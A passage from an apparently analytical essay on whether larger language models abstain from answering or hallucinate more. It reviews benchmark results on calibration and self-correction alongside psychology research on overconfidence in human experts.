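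Larger reasoning models can also be worse at acting on what they recognise. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) tested three families of reasoning models. The models were good at identifying irrelevant passages as unhelpful, but they often failed to recover when the researchers inserted the same passages into the models' own reasoning. After a short irrelevant passage, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, although larger models did better when nothing was inserted. In 29 of 30 failures the researchers examined, the model reconsidered its reasoning but stayed within the irrelevant line of thought. The test did not involve abstention, but it shows that the abilities to spot a problem and to act on it can change differently with size.

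### Evaluation and control in MEDLEY-BENCH

In *MEDLEY-BENCH*, Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish evaluation (judging the quality of reasoning) from control (which includes changing strategy when necessary and resisting unjustified pressure). They gave 35 models 130 ambiguous problems in areas such as medical diagnosis and code review. Each model analysed a problem alone, revised its analysis using a checklist, and revised it again after reading the views of eight AI analysts and a summary of their consensus. The researchers then scored the responses using rules and AI judges.

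The researchers conclude that evaluation improves with size within families while control does not. Their "families", however, mix releases. The Gemma series, for example, runs from Gemma 3N 4B through Gemma 2 9B and two Gemma 3 models to Gemma 4 31B. Their published scores give a different picture when the comparison stays within one release:

| Models, smallest to largest | Evaluation | Control |
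|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano, Mini, full | 46, 61, 66 | 62, 67, 73 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, full | 67, 68 | 81, 82 |
| Gemma 3 12B, 27B | 70, 73 | 76, 80 |
| Qwen 3 8B, 32B | 53, 60 | 68, 70 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, 397B | 62, 68 | 74, 79 |
| gpt-oss 20B, 120B | 42, 56 | 43, 68 |
| Llama 4 Scout, Maverick | 30, 37 | 37, 51 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, Sonnet | 78, 70 | 82, 74 |

Evaluation and control scores both rise with model size in seven of the eight rows. In the eighth, Claude 4.5, both are lower for Sonnet than for Haiku. Evaluation improves more than control in GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, but control improves more in gpt-oss and Llama 4. These scores do not support the claim that size improves only evaluation.

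The two scores may not measure very different things, because a single general factor accounted for 80% of the variation between models across the benchmark's four abilities. *MEDLEY-BENCH* also can't show whether confidence is calibrated, because 100 of its problems have no single correct answer. "Control" here mostly means revising an opinion well, which is only loosely related to withholding an answer.

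In one of the benchmark's checks, five models revised 37% of their claims on average when given a general request to review their work. They revised 96% when the request asked about the least certain claim, the best counter-argument and any contradictions. This bears on abstention because it shows that whether a model acts on its doubts can depend on how directly the prompt asks about them.

### What "better calibrated" means for abstention

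Researchers usually measure calibration error by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. *Metacognition in LLMs* reports that smaller models tend to be overconfident on all kinds of tasks, and larger ones mainly on difficult tasks. This fits the SimpleQA results, where the larger model in each OpenAI pair was less overconfident.

Calibration can improve with model size just because the larger model knows more, even if its stated confidence doesn't change. Suppose a small and a large model both state 90% confidence in every answer. If the small one is right 40% of the time and the large one 70%, the calibration error falls from 50 percentage points to 20. But the larger model's confidence is still useless for deciding which questions to skip, because it is the same for every question.

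Calibration can also change a great deal while the ranking of answers stays the same. In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, temperature scaling, which used one number per model, cut calibration error from 24–39 percentage points to 3–11 without changing the AUROC.

Cacioli compared one model size, Llama 3 8B, before and after instruction tuning. Its AUROC on trivia questions was 0.843 before tuning and 0.838 after, so tuning barely changed the ranking. Whether this holds at larger sizes is unknown, and *Metacognition in LLMs* treats the effect of post-training on self-evaluation as unsettled.

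The result can also depend on how confidence is measured. Steyvers and Peters, in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025), suggest that studies of models' confidence seem to conflict partly because some ask the model how sure it is and others infer confidence from its probabilities. A larger model may be better calibrated on one of these measures but not the other.

Sampling temperature, which is separate from temperature scaling, also causes differences. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli ran three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in all. In the tuned Llama 3 8B, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 increased the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.81 and the criterion from −2.85 to −2.07. In Cacioli's convention, a negative criterion means a lean toward high confidence, so this lean weakened.

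Accuracy fell in every condition, from 59% to 34% in the base Llama 3, so the higher AUROC did not mean that the models knew more. Cacioli's explanation is that a high temperature spreads out the confidence values, which makes right and wrong answers easier to separate. Two model sizes could therefore differ in AUROC because the same temperature setting affects them differently. Testing each size at several temperatures would show whether this happens.

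Rankings of models can even reverse with the choice of metric. In an early version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli compared four models on the same trivia questions:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 43% | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 43% | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 54% | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 60% | 0.75 | 1.05 |

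Mistral ranks first by AUROC and last by M-ratio, while Gemma 2 ranks last by AUROC and ties for first by M-ratio. Cacioli described the two rankings as fully inverted, although the two Llama models keep the same order in both. The reversal is weak evidence about the models because Cacioli later replaced these M-ratios.

The contrast between AUROC and accuracy is more useful, though it relies on automatic grading that Cacioli later found to miss many correct answers. When each model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, Mistral's accuracy rose by 28 points to 71%, while Gemma 2's rose by 17 points to 77%. Mistral gained more from abstaining because its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemma 2 still made fewer errors because its accuracy was higher before abstaining.

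## What studies of overconfident human experts imply

Psychologists have long asked whether people who know more about a subject are also better at recognising what they don't know. This resembles the question about model size, because learning could change how well people tell their right answers from their wrong ones, how much confidence they need before they answer, or how far their confidence exceeds their accuracy.

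### More information and more confidence

For *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), Stuart Oskamp gave 32 judges the life history of a young man in four instalments. Eight were practising clinical psychologists and the others were psychology students. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his attitudes and behaviour. Guessing would have given an accuracy of 20%. The judges' average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, but their accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%.

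The judges' calibration clearly worsened. They had to answer every question, so Oskamp could not observe any change in abstention, but a judge who answered only when at least 50% sure would presumably have answered far more questions by the end. The result is less relevant to larger models, which do get more questions right, than to a model that receives a longer prompt but learns nothing useful from it.

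*A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) notes that scholars almost universally advise clinicians to temper their confidence. Following that advice could improve calibration, but lowering every estimate by the same amount would not help a clinician tell which judgements are wrong.

In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) put 40 numerical questions to 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Half the questions were about the university and half were about the technology industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. For each question, participants gave a low and a high value and were supposed to be 90% sure that the truth lay between them.

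The true answer lay inside only about 40% of the intervals. On questions that asked for a percentage, the experts' intervals contained the true answer 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference that could be chance. The experts' intervals were better centred on the truth but narrower, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. If the errors followed a bell curve, both groups' intervals were about a third as wide as they needed to be. On questions that asked for a quantity, the experts did somewhat better (43% against 36%).

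So the experts used their extra knowledge mainly to give more precise answers, not more reliable ones. A larger model could similarly use its knowledge to answer more questions while getting the same share of its answers wrong.

People may also choose to give narrow intervals. Yaniv and Foster, in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, argue that people trade accuracy against informativeness when they communicate an estimate. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of a house that sells for $525,000. An estimate of $480,000 to $520,000 misses the price, but many people would prefer it to a correct estimate of $200,000 to $800,000. Someone who gives narrow intervals may be overconfident, or may accept a higher risk of error to be useful. Hit rates alone can't distinguish these explanations, just as counts of answers and abstentions can't distinguish a model's overconfidence from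 a low threshold for answering.

People may overestimate how often experts' intervals are right. McKenzie and colleagues asked a separate group of 136 students to predict the results for the percentage questions. The students expected experts' intervals to contain the true value about 75% of the time and novices' intervals 48% of the time. The estimate for experts was far too high, though the one for novices was nearly right.

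Overconfidence also depends on the form of the question. *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004) reports much less of it when people choose between two answers than when they give intervals.

### Wrong answers compared with "don't know"

The human study closest to research on hallucination rates is by Simone Lackner and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023. They analysed four large surveys of scientific knowledge, conducted in Europe and the United States over 30 years (*With little knowledge comes great confidence*, 2023, from LIP, the Portuguese research institute that led the study). The surveys included about 90,000 questionnaires in total, according to Nautilus' *A Little Bit of Science Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing*. Respondents marked each statement "true", "false" or "don't know".

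Lackner and colleagues divided the number of wrong answers by the number of "don't know" answers. They treated a high ratio as a sign of overconfidence, because someone who answers wrongly may have believed they knew the answer. With this method, people do not have to rate their own confidence or compare themselves with others.

With W wrong answers and A abstentions, this measure is W / A, while the hallucination rate is W / (W + A). A ratio of 1 corresponds to a hallucination rate of 50%, and a ratio of 3 corresponds to 75%. For any one person or model, the two measures rise and fall together.

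The ratio was highest among people with intermediate knowledge. This differs from the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the least competent people overestimate themselves the most. Joana Gonçalves-Sá, who coordinated the study, suggests that simplified accounts of science may raise people's confidence much more than their knowledge. People who learn more would then presumably discover how much these accounts left out.

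The ratio can also rise without any overconfidence, as the hallucination rate does in the earlier worked example. To check this for true-or-false questions, suppose a person's evidence about each statement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on m for true statements and −m for false ones. A larger m means more knowledge. Each person in the table below is perfectly calibrated and answers only when at least 75% sure.

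| Knowledge | Right | Wrong | Don't know | Wrong ÷ don't know | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (m = 0.5) | 27.5% | 5.5% | 67.0% | 0.08 | 8% |
| Intermediate (m = 1) | 67.4% | 6.1% | 26.5% | 0.23 | 19% |
| High (m = 2) | 95.8% | 1.1% | 3.1% | 0.37 | 27% |

The ratio more than quadruples even though everyone is calibrated and uses the same threshold, because learning turns "don't know" answers into right ones faster than it removes errors. The rise that Lackner and colleagues observed between low and intermediate knowledge could therefore have the same cause.

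This model doesn't explain the fall after the peak, because it predicts that the ratio keeps rising toward 0.5 as knowledge grows. For the ratio to fall, the best-informed people must be less overconfident than others or require more confidence before they answer.

The ratio can peak in the middle even when overconfidence declines steadily with knowledge. Suppose all three people intend to answer only when they are 85% sure. The least knowledgeable is so overconfident that they answer when their real chance of being right is only 70%. The person with intermediate knowledge answers when their real chance is 72%, and the best informed is calibrated, at 85%. Their ratios would be 0.16, 0.31 and 0.15.

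The survey format could add to the rise. Someone who knows nothing and guesses on every true-or-false statement will get about half of them right. They will therefore appear to have intermediate knowledge, with many wrong answers and no "don't knows". An equally ignorant person who always says "don't know" scores zero. This problem hardly affects open questions such as SimpleQA's, where a blind guess is almost never right.

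Besides using the ratio, Lackner and colleagues ran a new survey, analysed other researchers' data and used two direct measures of confidence. The direct measures also showed confidence growing faster than knowledge, which is better evidence of a real change in calibration than the ratio is. They caution that their measure may not work outside science or in surveys that heavily penalise wrong answers, and that the study does not show that knowledge causes overconfidence.

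If models followed the same pattern, hallucination rates would be highest at intermediate sizes. The Llama 3.1 models show this peak on the short questions in *HalluLens*, but the Claude 4.5 tiers and Qwen 3 do not.

### Claims to know things that do not exist

People also claim to know invented terms. Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning (*When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, 2015) asked people to rate their knowledge of personal finance and then their familiarity with a list of financial terms. Some of the terms, such as "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit", did not exist. People who thought they knew more about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. The effect was specific to the subject, so people who thought they knew biology tended to overclaim about biology.

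The researchers also tested whether people make these claims because they feel expert, by giving some participants an easy geography quiz and others a difficult one. The easy quiz made people feel more expert, and Bownds (2015), in *Overclaiming*, reports that it also led them to claim familiarity with nonexistent places.

This experiment is better evidence of the cause than a comparison between experts and novices, because an easy quiz can raise people's estimate of how much geography they know while teaching them little. In the worked example, a model that would get more questions right can reasonably answer on weaker evidence. The people who took the easy quiz seem to have behaved as though they had gained such knowledge. Their criterion for claiming knowledge loosened, probably because their confidence was inflated and not because they had become more willing to be wrong.

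James Bradley had earlier described a similar reluctance to admit ignorance in *Overconfidence in Ignorant Experts* (1981). Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning's follow-up study, *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (2024), found that true experts were less likely to claim knowledge they did not have, while self-perceived experts were more likely to. True expertise protected people most when they also considered themselves experts.

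This distinction may help explain why some specialised models abstain more than general models when asked about invented terms from their fields, while others abstain less. Training on medical text could teach a model to recognise real medical terms, which would help it notice invented ones. But it could instead mainly teach the model to write fluently about anything that sounds medical, including invented terms.

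Context matters for people as well as for models. OBHDP (2025), a newsletter from the journal that published the follow-up, describes later work in which the same researchers propose that overclaiming depends on the surrounding information.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked the central question in the title of a 1977 paper, *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?* They had people choose between two answers and say how sure they were. In one task, people judged whether a child's drawing came from Europe or Asia. They did little better than chance, but their average confidence was about two-thirds.

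On more familiar tasks, people who performed poorly were especially overconfident. Calibration was best among people who got about 80% of the answers right, and those who scored higher tended to be underconfident. Training on an unfamiliar task improved both accuracy and calibration. So knowledge improves calibration up to a point, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concluded that people were fairly insensitive to how much they knew.

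*Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* (Han and Dunning, 2024) compared the confidence of experts and nonexperts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment, separating right answers from wrong ones. The experts were less overconfident overall and more confident when they were right. But when they were wrong, they were at least as confident as the nonexperts.

Han and Dunning conclude that expertise makes people surer of what they know but less able to recognize what they don't. However, some of this pattern would appear even in a perfectly calibrated person. In the worked example, where discrimination stays fixed, the median confidence in a wrong answer is 12% for the model that would get 30% of the questions right and 33% for the one that would get 60% right. Because the second model is right more often, it should be more confident in general, and this raises its confidence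 in its wrong answers too.

Their other result is harder to explain in this way. Experts and nonexperts had similarly low scores on Murphy's resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between answers given at different levels of confidence. This counts against the idea that experts are much better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But the highest possible resolution is a(1 − a), where a is accuracy. It is 0.25 for someone who gets half the answers right and 0.16 for someone who gets 80% right. An expert with the same resolution as a nonexpert may therefore be somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

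The table sorts the findings by what changed. "Not measured" means that the published result does not allow that part to be separated out.

| Study and comparison | Discrimination | Criterion | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oskamp, more case information | Not measured | Not measured | Worse |
| McKenzie and colleagues, experts and novices | Not measured | Not measured | Similar or slightly better for experts |
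| Lackner and colleagues, levels of science knowledge | Not measured | Ratio leans most toward answering at intermediate knowledge | Confidence grows faster than knowledge |
| Atir and colleagues, higher self-rated knowledge | Not measured | Leans toward claiming knowledge | Probably worse |
| Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, more accurate people | Not measured | Not measured | Better up to about 80% accuracy |
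| Han and Dunning, experts and nonexperts | Similarly low resolution | Not measured | Less overconfident overall |

Most of these findings concern calibration, and even the two entries under criterion may reflect inflated confidence. None of the studies estimated how sure people needed to be before they would answer, which Kumaran and colleagues did for models. The studies are therefore weak evidence that knowledge lowers the threshold itself.

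### Weather forecasters and the hard–easy effect

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review for the US Defense Department, found that weather forecasters judged probabilities quite accurately, while most other people were overconfident. When people gave ranges that should have contained the truth 98% of the time, 20% to 50% of the true values fell outside them.

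Weather forecasters state probabilities every day and soon find out whether it rained. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that this practice explains the forecasters' skill, but add that nobody had established how much training or what kind of feedback was necessary. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* likewise reports that practice with immediate, clear feedback reduces overconfidence, but that such feedback is rare. McKenzie and colleagues describe another group that did well, professional auditors whose 98% ranges contained the truth 93% of the time. The auditors had received detailed training in judging probabilities, so their expertise in auditing may not explain the result.

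This evidence supports the view that training sets a model's behaviour. Ordinary right-or-wrong rewards give a model plenty of feedback on its answers but none on whether it was right to be unsure. A larger model trained this way resembles an expert who has seen many cases but has never had to give probabilities and then learn how accurate they were.

Difficulty also affects calibration, whatever a person's expertise. Moore and Healy report in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* that people overestimate their performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones, a pattern called the hard–easy effect. It can arise simply because people's estimates vary less than their results. Someone who expects to score 70% on every test will be 20 points overconfident when they score 50% and 20 points underconfident when they score 90%.

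A larger model may likewise look less overconfident only because the same benchmark is easier for it. On a harder benchmark, some of the overconfidence may return.

Random error in confidence can produce a similar pattern. Suppose a person answers equal numbers of questions on which they have a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of being right. Their stated confidence is equally likely to be 20 points too low, exactly right or 20 points too high, so it is correct on average. But they state 90% only when they have overestimated their chance on a 70% question, so 70% of those answers are right. Of the answers they give at 10% confidence, 30% are right.

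In *Confidence in judgment*, Harvey (1997) describes the proposal that overconfidence is a statistical artefact of this kind, but objects that its supporters seem to use "overconfidence" for something quite different from what psychologists had set out to explain. In the example, random error makes the most confident answers look overconfident, but it does not raise average confidence above average accuracy. Random error therefore could not explain Oskamp's result, where the gap between those two averages grew from 7 to 25 percentage points.

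The errors matter for abstention even if their cause is statistical. If the person in the example answers only when at least 80% sure, 30% of their answers will be wrong. If their confidence were corrected, none of the questions would meet the 80% threshold.

The choice of questions can also make people look overconfident. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that some questions are deceptive, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. If a test contains too many of them, even a sensible person will look overconfident. TruthfulQA and SimpleQA could both have this problem because of how their writers selected questions.

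### Where the comparison with models fails

Good human experts may avoid saying "I don't know" for fear of looking incompetent, because poor experts often have to say it. Rutgers' *Expertise as a Liability* describes research in which experts who learned that they had been wrong could become more overconfident. The researchers attribute this to a threat to the participants' identity as experts. The tendency was weaker when participants wrote a short paragraph beforehand about values important to them.

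A model's threshold for answering comes from its training and instructions, so a remedy that protects a human expert's self-image has no obvious equivalent for models. People's preferences can still influence a model through human feedback, but the developer can change what that feedback rewards.

Concern for reputation does not explain all human overclaiming. Atir and colleagues warned some participants that the list contained invented terms, which should have discouraged anyone who only wanted to look knowledgeable. Participants who rated their own knowledge higher were still more likely to claim they knew the invented terms. Models could show a similar effect, because this part of overclaiming depends on misjudging what one knows.

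Self-rated expertise has no clear equivalent in a model. People judge how much they know about finance or geography, and an easy quiz can change that judgment. A model may have no stable estimate of its own knowledge, or it may have several that disagree, as its answer probabilities and stated ratings often do. Researchers could adapt the quiz experiment by putting easy or difficult questions earlier in the prompt and then asking about invented names. If easy questions made a model accept more of the invented names, its size and training could not explain the increase, because neither would have changed.

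Human experts also differ from novices in ways that large models need not differ from small ones. People choose what to study, and those who choose a subject may have been more confident to begin with. Lackner and colleagues compared people with different levels of knowledge rather than following the same people as they learned. By contrast, a developer can train a small and a large model on the same text, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of greater capacity. An expert's advantage in knowledge is usually confined to one field, whereas a larger model's tends to extend to nearly every subject, so the larger model has no obvious counterpart to the boundary between an expert's field and unfamiliar subjects.
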